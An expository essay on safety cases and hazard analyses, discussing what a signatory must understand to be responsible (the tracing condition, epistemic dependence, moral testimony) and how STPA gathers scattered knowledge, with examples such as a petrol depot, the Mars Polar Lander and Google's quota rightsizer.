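# Hazard Analyses and Safety Cases as Carriers of System Understanding

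## Signing for a system that no one person fully understands

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A hazard analysis is a methodical search for the dangerous states a system could enter and the ways it could reach them. Engineers write both for nuclear plants, oil platforms and military aircraft, and some AI developers have recently adopted safety cases too. Someone then has to read the finished documents, decide whether the system may go ahead, and sign.

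The signatory of a safety case approves the document and accepts responsibility for the decision that rests on it. For a large system, the document can run to hundreds of pages written by different specialists. One may cover the steel, another the control software, and a third how operators behave towards the end of a night shift, and each takes the others' work largely on trust. The signatory probably knows less about steel than the first specialist and less about software than the second, but still has to answer for how steel, software and tired operators behave together.

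The people named at the end of a safety document take on different degrees of responsibility. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure for the teams that buy military equipment, distinguishes three acts. Someone who *agrees* a document accepts that, to their knowledge, it fairly represents the current situation. Someone who *endorses* it asserts that it meets policy, procedure and good practice. Someone who *authorises* it lets it be issued and accepts responsibility, which for the project's safety delegate includes accepting the safety risks. Only the person who authorises is a signatory in the full sense. Oddly, the procedure explicitly limits agreement to what the signer knows but sets no such limit on authorisation, which carries more responsibility.

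The signatory may also refuse to sign. Under the same procedure, "not safe enough" is a legitimate conclusion for a safety case. The duty holder, the person legally accountable for operating the system safely, then decides whether to use it anyway.

### Searching for danger and arguing that it is under control

A hazard analysis and a safety case both start from a loss, meaning an outcome that the people concerned will not accept. Losses can include more than death and injury. A glossary from Eclipse, the open-source software foundation, reproduces the *STPA Handbook*'s sample list for a vehicle (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), which includes loss of life, a failed mission and loss of customer satisfaction. Someone has to choose which losses matter before any analysis can begin.

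A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under what Thomas (2013) calls "a particular set of worst-case environment conditions". The phrase comes from *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, a set of slides on a method that treats safety as a problem of control. A car ten metres behind a lorry at motorway speed is in a hazardous state, even though nothing in the car has broken and on most days the lorry does not brake and no one is hurt. The driver can control the gap but not the lorry, so it makes sense to apply the word "hazard" to the gap.

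Definitions of "hazard" vary, though. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), which binds the ministry's contractors when a contract invokes it, any "item, event, activity, or situation" with the potential to cause harm is a hazard, so the lorry would be one too. Two teams who use the word differently will produce hazard lists that don't match, and a signatory who compares the lists needs to know why.

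A hazard analysis identifies such states and how the system could enter them. Under the ministry's standard, the findings go into a hazard log, a running record of the hazards, the sequences of events that could turn them into accidents, and the measures against them. The safety case then argues that those measures are good enough. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the UK nuclear regulator's guidance for its inspectors, says a safety case should identify a facility's hazards through a systematic process and link claims to evidence through arguments. One example it gives is the claim that nuclear fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal operation and foreseeable faults. The evidence might be test results or calculations, and the argument explains why they bear on the claim.

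Hazard analysis suits people who are good at finding trouble, while writing a safety case suits people who are good at showing that the trouble is under control. The safety case also depends on the analysis, because nobody can argue that a hazard is controlled if nobody has thought of it, and a reader will see no gap in the argument where a missed hazard should be. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use the established term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a conclusion, and they say the cure lies in the underlying risk management. The problem is an old one. Charles Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, recalled a safety case exercise that had "produced a large amount of paper".

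### "Comprehensible"

Most British writers on safety cases quote the definition in the ministry's standard, which defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument and evidence together must provide "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

Of those three adjectives, "compelling" and "comprehensible" depend on a reader, whereas an argument can be valid even if nobody reads it. So a safety case that nobody can follow fails the definition even if every statement in it is true.

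The definition does not specify who must be able to comprehend the safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation is more specific. It says that a safety case should be "understandable and useable", and that the people with direct responsibility for safety should clearly own it. Its guidance covers several kinds of reader. Operators and maintenance staff use the case to run the plant. Engineers need to see how its parts depend on one another. Senior managers rely on it for decisions they will have to answer for.

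Writing one text for all of these people is hard, so the usual solution is a hierarchy of documents. In the nuclear version, the top report describes the facility, summarises the main hazards and how the plant controls them, and makes sense on its own. The design justifications sit below it, and the experimental results and reliability data are at the bottom, each in language that its own readers can understand. The UK Ministry of Defence procedure is similar. The person who approves the report needs a concise summary of the arguments and their strength, while a regulator needs considerably more technical detail. The approver signs the safety case report, not the body of evidence itself. The report summarises that evidence as it stood at a particular time.

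The layers make each part readable, but the signatory can understand the summary and the specialists can understand their annexes without anyone understanding the whole case. Merging everything into one volume does not obviously help. A note in the UK Ministry of Defence standard says that a single safety case might reduce complexity but might also grow so large that it becomes hard to understand, and then recommends a single case where possible. When the material is split, the difficulty shifts to understanding how the parts fit together, which is presumably why the nuclear regulator expects clear interfaces between safety cases and a demonstration of safety from all of them taken together.

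### From Windscale to the AI developers

Safety cases are a British invention, and accidents did much to spread them. In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale caught fire. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* traces the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate to that fire, and Feakins and colleagues date the safety case's formal introduction in the nuclear industry to 1965. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works among the disasters that shaped the idea. On 6 July 1988, fire and explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, according to Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that every operator should have to submit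 a safety case for each of its installations. The Health and Safety Executive, the regulator, says the resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reports that operators submitted 215 safety cases for existing installations and designs, all on time except one that was a day late. The regulator then needed a transitional period to assess them all.

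Safety cases appealed partly because of dissatisfaction with the earlier approach, in which regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally told designers which rules to follow. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the accidents of the 1960s to 1980s brought that approach into question. A designer who had met every rule had little reason to ask whether the whole system was safe, which a safety case obliges the developer to do. The practice has since spread to defence, aerospace, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, but whether it prevents accidents is much less certain. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence either way. Practitioners' opinions are mostly favourable, they write, but critics think safety cases give false assurance because they are hard to write and review well.

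AI developers came to the idea around 2024. That year, the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic, focusing on frontier AI models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Buhl and colleagues recommended the method but conceded that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the new processes the company had introduced.

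### Scattered knowledge and missing knowledge

A signatory can be ignorant of something in two different ways. In the first, the knowledge exists but is *scattered* among several people. Suppose Ana has invited guests to dinner and knows that one of them, Tom, is allergic to peanuts, while Ben knows that he thickened the sauce with peanut butter. Together they know enough to keep Tom away from the sauce, but neither knows that he is in danger. A shared list of the guests' allergies and the ingredients would solve the problem.

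Now suppose that Tom is also allergic to cashews, but he has never eaten one and nobody, including Tom, knows about the allergy. Ana and Ben could list everything they know, and Tom would still be at risk from the dessert. This knowledge is *missing*, so they can't get it by talking to each other. Someone has to discover it, either through an allergy test or when Tom has a reaction.

Large engineering projects routinely scatter knowledge because they divide the work among contractors. The UK Ministry of Defence standard warns that misunderstandings can arise where technical and organisational boundaries coincide, especially when several contractors' products are combined in a larger system. Its remedy resembles Ana and Ben's list. Each contractor must record what it has assumed about neighbouring systems and what other contractors may assume about its own, including details such as the strongest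 electromagnetic field to expect or the delay in a data stream. Contractors must then reconcile the assumptions that clash. A note to the standard says that such a scheme "will not be infallible", because contractors can only partly foresee how people will use their product.

The standard offers less help with missing knowledge, and it is difficult to see how it could offer more. It requires contractors who use new technology to consider "previously unseen failure modes", and a note adds that such systems might need closer monitoring and more frequent analysis. Engineers must therefore imagine failures that no one has seen, while monitoring and analysis mostly catch a failure after it has begun. With trained AI models, the problem extends to the product itself, because developers can have the complete model and still be unable to explain why it behaves as it does.

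Scattered knowledge and missing knowledge look the same to a signatory, because neither gap is visible. Scattered knowledge can be brought together through better documents and conversations between people who do not normally talk. If nobody has the knowledge, the system needs experiments, cautious trials, and monitoring in service, and sometimes the signatory should refuse to sign. A signatory who mistakes missing knowledge for scattered knowledge will call another meeting when more testing is needed.

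### Two questions

Can a hazard analysis or safety case combine knowledge that no single engineer holds? And does signing one after review show that the signer understands the system well enough to be responsible for it?

The first question is whether documents can convey an integrated understanding, a grasp of how a system's parts, people and surroundings combine to cause or prevent harm. The shared dinner list gives some reason to hope they can, at least where the knowledge is scattered.

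Even when a safety case brings together the knowledge of many specialists, the person who signs it may not understand the system. The procedures allow the signatory to read only a summary, and no one can tell from the signature whether they spent a month with the evidence or an afternoon with the executive summary. The signatory also has to make judgements that the document does not settle. The UK Ministry of Defence standard leaves it to an accountable person to judge whether a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable; the safety case only supports that judgement. A project may also go ahead with "caveats", temporary limits on how people may use the equipment while some safety information is still incomplete. The Ministry's procedure has the responsible person consider whether several caveats might interact in a way that makes the system less safe. If no specialist has written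 about that combination, the signatory has to understand the system well enough to see the problem, or at least to know whom to ask.

A signatory might understand a system poorly despite a good safety case or, after twenty years around a plant, understand it thoroughly despite a poor one. People disagree about how well someone must understand a system to be responsible for it. One demanding answer is the tracing condition, which requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to a proper technical and moral understanding in at least one person who designs or uses it.

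## What the person who signs has to understand

The tracing condition grew out of a debate about autonomous weapons. Diplomats and campaigners agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but those who would have to regulate or build them had no detailed account of what the phrase meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered two necessary conditions for such control, which they also meant for civilian machines such as self-driving cars. The tracking condition requires the machine's behaviour to change when the relevant human moral reasons change. The tracing condition is the relevant one for the person who signs, because it concerns people.

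The tracing condition covers everything the system does and requires "proper technical and moral understanding" from at least one of the people who design or deploy it. For the technical part, that person must be "in the position to understand" what the system can do and how using it might affect the world. For the moral part, they must be in a position to understand that other people may legitimately react to them, for instance with blame, because of what the system does.

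The same person has to meet both parts of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a weapon whose programmers know its limits well but assume that the military commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but, for lack of training, think the weapon is more capable than it is. Together the two groups have all the necessary understanding, but no one person meets both parts. The result is a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and nobody is properly responsible for it. A safety case can produce the same split if the people who write it know the system's weak points but leave the responsibility to a signatory who thinks more highly of the system than they do.

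### "In the position to understand"

In one wording of the condition, the person "understands or is in the position to understand" the system. A later restatement in the same paper keeps only the second half. On a generous reading, even a signatory who had the training, the time and the document but never opened it would meet the condition.

The concession makes sense for deciding whom to blame. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) hold that people do not truly deserve blame for what they did not know, unless their ignorance was negligent. But the concession is too generous for preventing accidents. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to help find a culprit, but they also want people along the chain who can and will act to prevent harm, and an unopened document does not enable anyone to do that. A signatory who is in a position to understand the system should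 therefore have done so by the time they sign.

The phrase also places a demand on everyone around the signatory. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an airline pilot who has to check, before flying, that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do, such as avoid a collision. He may delegate the inspection, and he has to rely on engineers and mechanics. If they have let him down, the responsibility may trace back to them. The designers have to make the pilot's check possible. By the same reasoning, an organisation that hands over eight hundred pages on a Friday and expects a signature on Monday has not put the signatory in a position to understand them. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that naming a responsible person does not satisfy the condition unless that person has the right training and a practical means of acting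 on the responsibility.

It remains an open question how deeply the signatory must understand the system. Kozlovski asks whether it is enough to know how a system typically behaves, or whether one needs an expert's knowledge of its inner logic, and notes that the framework is deliberately vague so that it can suit different settings. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a matter of degree, with control increasing as a person gains practical skill and theoretical knowledge. That approach works for comparing two designs but helps a signatory less, because they must either sign or refuse.

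### Making a decision one's own

The condition adapts an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On their account, people are responsible for an action if they had "guidance control" over it. This requires, first, that the process that led to the action responds to reasons. Someone whose agoraphobia keeps them indoors when they see good reason to go out and help a stranger lacks this control. Second, the process must be the person's own, and tracing develops this requirement.

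People make a decision process their own by taking responsibility for it. This means seeing that their decisions affect the world, seeing that others may react to them morally because of those effects, and basing both beliefs on appropriate evidence. The first two requirements correspond roughly to the technical and moral parts of the tracing condition. The condition doesn't list evidence separately, although the word "proper" may cover it. Evidence matters for a signatory, who could correctly believe that a plant is safe but base that belief only on how unconcerned the project manager seemed.

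Tracing is an older idea about responsibility over time. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving well at the moment of the crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also give the example of people who settle an important matter by tossing a coin. These people know they have chosen a random procedure, so they can't blame the coin. A signatory who knowingly approves a safety case unread seems to be in much the same position.

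### Believing on good authority

Nobody can check every calculation in a large safety case, so anyone who signs one has to take much of it on trust. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that such trust is rational. His central idea is that one person can have good reasons to believe something by having good reasons to believe that someone else has them. The first person need not be able to carry out the inquiry, judge the evidence or even understand it.

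Hardwig says a layperson can do little to check an expert. Good questions will expose only the more obvious frauds and incompetents. Asking a second expert about the first means depending on the second expert too. A layperson may raise an objection, but only someone with the relevant expertise can tell whether it is a good one. Hardwig does accept that laypeople may refuse to defer when they have reason to think an expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Signatories should take this exception seriously, because the people who write a safety case often work for an organisation that wants it accepted.

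Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting its data, and many of the authors would not have known how a given number in it came about. Hardwig reduces such teamwork to a chain of people who rely on one another, and a safety case has much the same form. Suppose a metallurgist knows that a platform's steel will withstand a certain fire, and a programmer knows that the software will shut off the gas within ten seconds. An engineer has checked neither claim, but knows that *if* the steel holds and the software acts in time, the crew will be able to escape. The signatory knows that the engineer is competent. Does anyone know that the crew will be able to escape?

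Hardwig leaves readers to choose between two answers. Either people can know things "vicariously", without the evidence and perhaps without full understanding, or only the group knows, and its members may say "we know" but not "I know". In both cases, he insists that a chain of authority must end with someone who has the evidence. For the steel and the software it does. But the fire might also burn through the cable that powers the software. If nobody has looked into that, nobody has the evidence, and the signatory has no basis for trusting the three excellent engineers about it.

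*Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* disputes one step in Hardwig's reasoning by proposing that a good reason to trust an expert is evidence for what the expert claims. Hardwig had foreseen this objection and thought that most of his conclusions would survive it, provided that the layperson's reasons still depend on the expert's. That dependence matters for a signatory because if six managers approve a document, each trusting the same stress calculation, their approvals do not strengthen the case for the steel.

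### From knowing why to understanding

A signatory who reads the summary learns the specialists' reasons, so they no longer rely on authority alone. They can correctly report that a tank is safe because it has two independent forms of overfill protection, but they may still have no idea what would happen if the protection were different.

The philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes understanding why something is so from knowing why by what a person can do. Routley (2024), in *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem*, summarises the abilities as following an explanation, giving one, drawing the conclusion from the reasons, and doing the same in relevantly similar cases. Hills was writing about morality, but the abilities carry over easily to engineering.

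Suppose the tank stores petrol. A gauge closes the inlet valve when the tank is nearly full, and a separate switch near the rim closes it if the gauge fails. Each device fails about once in every hundred times it is needed. According to the safety case, the two fail for unrelated reasons, so both will fail together only about once in ten thousand times.

To *follow the explanation*, the signatory has to see that "unrelated" matters because multiplying one hundredth by one hundredth gives the right answer only if one device's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. To *give it in their own words*, they might say that the depot has two ways of noticing a full tank and that nothing anyone knows of would disable both. A signatory who can only say "diverse redundant protection" has not shown much understanding, which is why reviewers sometimes have people teach an argument back to them.

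The signatory should be able to work out roughly how safe the tank is from the wiring and the failure records, without seeing the document's conclusion. Someone who can do this will notice when a document claims more than its evidence supports.

*Changed cases* are the hardest test. Suppose that a year later a contractor proposes to run both devices from a single power supply. The supply will be dead on one in a thousand of the occasions when the devices are needed, and the valve will then stay open. The chance of an overfill on those occasions rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, although both devices work as well as before. A signatory who understands the argument will object before anyone calculates the new risk, while one who knows only the stated reason may well reply that the tank still has its gauge and its switch. Since approval usually covers years in which people modify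 the system, the ability to judge changes is probably worth more than the others.

### Whether understanding can pass by testimony

The problem would be smaller if specialists could pass on their understanding by telling the signatory what they know. Hills thinks that testimony cannot do this for moral understanding. As Routley reports her view, someone who defers directly to another person's moral opinion ends up without the understanding that virtue and morally worthy action need. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her contrast between a person who is "her own moral compass" and one who merely has access to a compass. Many signatories are like the second person, in that they have excellent staff to consult.

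Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, surveys several other explanations of what might be wrong with trusting moral testimony, including that there is no moral knowledge to pass on and that relying on others damages one's character. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), which criticizes Hills, agrees that testimony yields at best knowledge, not understanding, but denies that this makes relying on it bad or that people would understand more by ignoring reliable advice. A signatory can accept both that listening to the metallurgist is sensible and that it does not by itself make the signatory understand metal.

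The debate also suggests that a signatory can delegate some questions more easily than others. Boyd's *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* discusses the observation that people readily defer to others on empirical matters, while pure deference on moral matters looks odd. How often the gauge fails is an empirical question, but whether the people who live beside the depot should have to bear the remaining risk is a moral one. It is normal for a signatory to say "the engineers told me the failure rate", but "the engineers told me the risk was acceptable" is a worse answer, because deciding whether to accept the risk was the signatory's job.

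Much also depends on what counts as testimony. Being told that the tank is safe does not teach anyone to handle the shared power supply. A conversation might, if the engineer explains the argument, the signatory tries it on a new case and gets it wrong, and the engineer shows them where. The signatory then gains an ability, although they still could not have designed the gauge. Even if Hills is right about bare assertion, it does not follow that specialists cannot help someone to understand. The signatory has to do some of the work, and reading a summary rarely makes them do it.

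### How much is enough?

One possible standard is that the signatory must understand how the system works inside. The tank gives this some support, since spotting the danger in the shared supply required some knowledge of the wiring. But applied to a whole system, the standard would disqualify almost everyone. Hardwig's physicists did not understand the whole of their own experiment. Machine learning makes the standard even harder to meet because, as Burton and colleagues point out, even the manufacturers often cannot explain a system's decisions after the event. Someone could accept this and conclude that nobody should sign for such systems. Even then, knowing how a system works would not be sufficient, as the programmers of the imagined weapon knew this well and took no responsibility for its use.

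A less demanding standard is that the signatory should understand the hazards, the controls, the assumptions behind them and the limits of safe use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven come close to this when they discuss what a general must consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. Their list, taken from the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, includes whether civilians may be present, whether staff could switch the weapon off at once, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. The general would need serious preparation to answer these questions, but would not need to read the code.

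Burton and colleagues describe a medical system that can be used to test this standard. The AI Clinician recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses 48 variables to sort each patient into one of 750 states, and bases its recommendations on the current state without using the patient's history. It uses only data in the electronic record. Some fluid losses are not recorded, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who a doctor at the bedside can see already has too much. A hospital director can understand that limit without understanding reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train the system.

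The same director should also question the control that is supposed to deal with it, which is that a human clinician makes the final decision. Burton and colleagues warn that busy clinicians may come to rely on the recommendations without questioning them. The evidence is also limited. The developers tested the system by estimating how its advice would have compared with what doctors actually did, since following the advice on real patients might have been dangerous. An intelligent person who is not an engineer can understand all of this, and would then be much better placed to decide than someone who could recite the training algorithm.

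The standard is hard to apply when nobody can state the limits. Burton and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car's vision system that assigns an 83 per cent probability that an object is a pedestrian in one video frame and 26 per cent in the next, although a person would see no difference between the two. On Hills's account, people show understanding in how they handle similar cases, but a signatory's sense of which cases are similar to the machine may be worthless here. The usual response is to restrict the system, for instance to mapped streets where engineers already have data. This makes the car less useful, but it replaces some of the missing knowledge with a boundary that a signatory can understand and enforce.

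According to a third view, the organisation understands the system and the signature only settles who is accountable. Hardwig's "we know" gives this view some philosophical backing, and it describes how complex systems get built. *What's my role?* (2024) lists software developers, data scientists, suppliers and regulators among the many people who contribute to the safety of a critical AI system. But an organisation can have every relevant fact while no one in it sees the danger, as happened with the weapon and could happen with the burning cable. The view also makes it easy to assign responsibility to the wrong people. *What's my role?* notes that human operators who compensate for an AI system's uncertainties can be blamed for outputs they had no part in creating. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes instead that a person's responsibility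 should match their ability and authority to control the system.

The tracing condition does not require the person who understands the plant to be the person who signs the safety case. A company could meet it with a chief engineer who understands the plant and accepts responsibility for it, while a director who understands very little signs. That arrangement is bad if the engineer cannot stop the plant and the director does not know when to. The company would then need to give the engineer the authority to stop the plant or make sure the director understands it.

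The middle standard is the most defensible for a signatory, but they should also understand the mechanism wherever the safety argument depends on it. For the tank, they should know what the gauge and the switch share. They need to know how the gauge measures petrol only if the switch measures it the same way.

### Four kinds of responsibility

People often call a signatory "responsible" without saying in what sense. Suppose the depot's contractor wires both devices to one power supply six months after the approval and tells no one. The supply fails, petrol overflows, and a worker is burned.

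The signatory may not be blameworthy. Burton and colleagues set out two traditional requirements for moral responsibility: control over the action, and relevant knowledge of it and its likely consequences. A signatory who had no way of learning about the rewiring seems to lack both. If the signatory had never asked how anyone would report such changes, the ignorance begins to look negligent and becomes a weaker excuse.

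The signatory is still *accountable*, in the sense of having to explain and justify the approval. Santoni de Sio and colleagues use "moral accountability" for the capacity to understand and explain a system one is part of, while Kozlovski calls the duty to explain "answerability" and uses "accountability" to mean being a fit target for blame. A signatory who never understood the argument can explain only who told them to sign, which does not justify the approval.

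*Legal liability* follows different rules, and paying compensation proves little about who understood the system. Under English law, an employer can have to compensate the victims of an employee's negligence without having been at fault. Burton and colleagues point out that this claim disappears if a machine replaces the employee, because a machine is not a legal person and cannot commit the wrong. The victim may then bear the loss, a problem they call the liability gap. A manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time would not have revealed the defect, so the law permits companies to deploy technology that they do not fully understand.

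Lastly, a *role* brings duties that exist before anything goes wrong. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses people who cannot watch every step an AI agent takes and so set its rules in advance. In the paper's account, their role carries an obligation, and they must afterwards answer for what happened whether or not they were at fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions. The paper distinguishes people who actually carry out this role from those who have only been formally assigned it by an organisation. Like them, a signatory sets conditions and then steps back. At the depot, the signatory's role included making sure that changes to the wiring would come back for approval.

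To do that role well, the signatory may need to get involved before there is a document to sign. Burton and colleagues say one source of responsibility gaps is the "semantic gap", the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. A self-driving car that never crosses a solid white line obeys a traffic law, but if it stops dead behind an obstacle, the car following may hit it. They suggest that engineers, legal experts and people with sound moral judgement work through such borderline cases during design, compare their verdicts with their principles and with what is technically possible, and revise all of these until they fit together. They admit that this process doesn't address problems that arise after the design stage and would need firm limits to finish on time. A signatory who took part in those discussions would have practised reasoning about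 changed cases before the safety case existed.

### Questions to answer with the document closed

A signatory who has understood enough should be able to answer these from memory, in plain words:

- Who could this system hurt, and why is it acceptable to expose them to the risk that remains?
- What are the worst hazards, and what keeps each one under control?
- What single event could defeat several of those controls at once? For the tank, it is the loss of a shared power supply.
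- What does the argument assume about the people who use the system and the place where they use it, and who would notice if that stopped being true?
- Where, or for what purpose, must nobody use it?
- Which important claims do I accept only on someone's word, why do I trust that person, and what do they gain if I sign?
- What does nobody know yet, and how might we find out before someone gets hurt?
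- What change would make me withdraw my approval, and do I have the power to stop the system if it happens?

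## Gathering scattered knowledge in a hazard analysis

A signatory can answer these questions only if someone has already looked for the hazards, and the people who look rarely know the whole system either. At the petrol depot, the electrical contractor knows which devices share a power supply, the supplier knows how often the gauge fails, and the night operator knows what people do about an alarm that keeps sounding for no reason. The analysts have to collect such facts and work out which combinations are dangerous. How well they do this depends a good deal on their method.

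### Part by part, or back from one bad event

In *failure modes and effects analysis*, engineers take a system one part at a time and write down how each part could fail and what would follow. The depot's gauge might stick, the switch might corrode and the valve might jam. The valve specialist can fill in the rows about the valve without talking to anyone else. This makes the work easy to divide, but it also means nobody has to think about the valve and the gauge together.

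A *fault tree* starts from a single bad event, such as petrol overflowing, and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. One route to an overflow requires both the gauge and the switch to fail, so the analyst joins the two failures with an "and" and multiplies their probabilities. The failure of a power supply shared by both devices belongs in the tree as a separate route, but someone has to tell the analyst about the wiring.

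Leveson and Thomas argue that both methods depend on taking a system apart, studying the pieces and combining the results. This works if the pieces behave the same way alone as they do together, if no feedback loops connect them, and if their interactions can be considered two at a time. These assumptions were true or close enough for older electromechanical equipment, but they often fail for systems that rely heavily on software.

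One example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to shut off its descent engines as soon as it touched the ground. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect the touchdown, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody put it in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. However, the software engineers had decided to start it early to spread the load on the processor. The software registered a false signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

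Someone evidently knew about the false signals, and someone else knew about the early start. Neither fact is alarming by itself, and neither describes a broken part, so an analyst looking for broken parts has no reason to consider them together. The *STPA Primer* calls such events component interaction accidents. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, illustrate the same point with two overlapping circles, one for scenarios in which something fails and one for scenarios that are unsafe. Fault trees cover the overlap. Failure modes analysis also finds failures that endanger nobody, but both methods leave out unsafe scenarios in which nothing has failed.

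Leveson and Thomas conclude that methods that break a system into parts cannot find such causes. That is probably too strong, since an analyst can add a box to a fault tree that reads "software mistakes leg movement for touchdown". But the analyst has to think of that cause first, and a list of parts and their failure rates offers little help.

### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson and Thomas propose System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) instead. It is based on the assumption that accidents happen when a controller does not keep a system within safe limits, whether or not a part breaks. A *controller* is anything responsible for keeping the system within those limits, such as a thermostat, a pilot, a program or a regulator.

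Falzone and Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, take four requirements for control from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process and a way to observe its state. The lander's software had all four, but the signal it used to observe the lander's state came from a leg unfolding.

Falzone and Sloss explain why Google adopted STPA for the software behind its services. Their main example is a program called the quota rightsizer. Google gives some of its internal services a quota, a limit on the computing resources each may use. If a service consistently uses less than its quota, the rightsizer automatically reduces the quota so that the spare capacity is not wasted.

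### Losses and hazards

In the first step of STPA, the people with a stake in the system list the losses. Engineers then describe the hazards. Leveson and Thomas advise against listing more than about seven to ten, and against using the word "unsafe" in any of them, because it leaves the danger unspecified. The team then reverses each hazard to get a constraint, so "aircraft come too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart". The written result is short and links every hazard to the losses it could cause.

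Falzone and Sloss do not list losses for the rightsizer, but an obvious one is that people cannot use a service they depend on. The team could define the hazard behind this loss as "a critical service's quota, current or scheduled, is below what it needs". The system is then in a hazardous state as soon as the rightsizer schedules a harmful cut, and if the cut is set for next month, the engineers have a month to do something about it. If the team instead wrote "a critical service has less computing capacity than it needs", nobody would have a reason to worry until the cut took effect. Falzone and Sloss count the waiting period as hazardous. They see the extra time as a major advantage of looking for hazards, because a chain of failures often leaves almost no time to react after the last one.

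### The control structure

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Controllers with more authority go higher up. Down arrows represent control actions, and up arrows represent feedback. An arrow means only that a channel exists. Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that anyone will obey commands or that feedback will be accurate.

For each controller, the analyst also records how it makes decisions and its *process model*, which is its representation of what it controls. This is a mental model if the controller is a person, and may be a few stored values if it is software. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) draws the lander's accident as a sequence in which the false touchdown signal led to a process model with the spacecraft on the ground, which led to the command to shut off the thrusters.

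Leveson and Thomas use aircraft brakes to show how a team can work out what feedback a controller needs. The brake computer is responsible for pulsing the brakes in a skid, so it must be able to detect one, which it could do from wheel speed. If the analyst sees no arrow for wheel speed on the diagram, they have found a gap before anyone has discussed a failure.

The same questions apply to the rightsizer. Google delayed the rightsizer's quota cuts so that engineers could intervene if a new quota was wrong, which makes the engineers controllers too.

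| Controller | Responsibility | What it needs to know | Where that comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightsizer | Reduce quotas that services do not use | How much each service is using | Usage figures from the quota system |
| Engineers | Stop a wrong cut before it takes effect | Which cuts are pending | ? |

One person can rarely complete such a table. The rightsizer's programmers know how it decides, while the people who maintain the data collectors know what goes into the usage figures. Only the engineers on call can say which messages they receive and which they read.

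Google's engineers more often draw dataflow diagrams, which show data moving between components. *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* shows one with 33 boxes and a tangle of arrows, which Holthaus says is simple by the company's standards. Such a diagram does not distinguish a command from a report or show which component is in charge. A control structure for a Google system typically has 10 to 15 boxes. Holthaus describes one with only four, which his team drew with the system's experts. They noticed immediately that one controller was not getting the information it needed for its decisions.

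### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the team asks when each control action would lead to a hazard. Nearly every useful control action is safe in some contexts and dangerous in others, and Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways it can be dangerous. The examples below show what a team might write for the action "reduce a service's quota". Only the second comes from Falzone and Sloss.

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
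|---|---|
| Missing | The rightsizer leaves an idle service's quota alone while a critical service is short of capacity |
| Given in the wrong context or amount | The rightsizer cuts a quota below what the service needs |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The rightsizer cuts a quota before anyone has had time to check the new figure |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The rightsizer lowers a quota in stages and carries on after the service becomes busy |

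The full entry names the controller, the action, the context and the hazard. The context must be the real state of the system, not the state in the controller's process model, because the next step covers why that model might be wrong. The team then reverses the entry to produce the requirement that the rightsizer must not reduce a quota below what the service currently requires. Falzone and Sloss point out that such requirements help people plan tests and understand a system whose behaviour nobody has fully documented.

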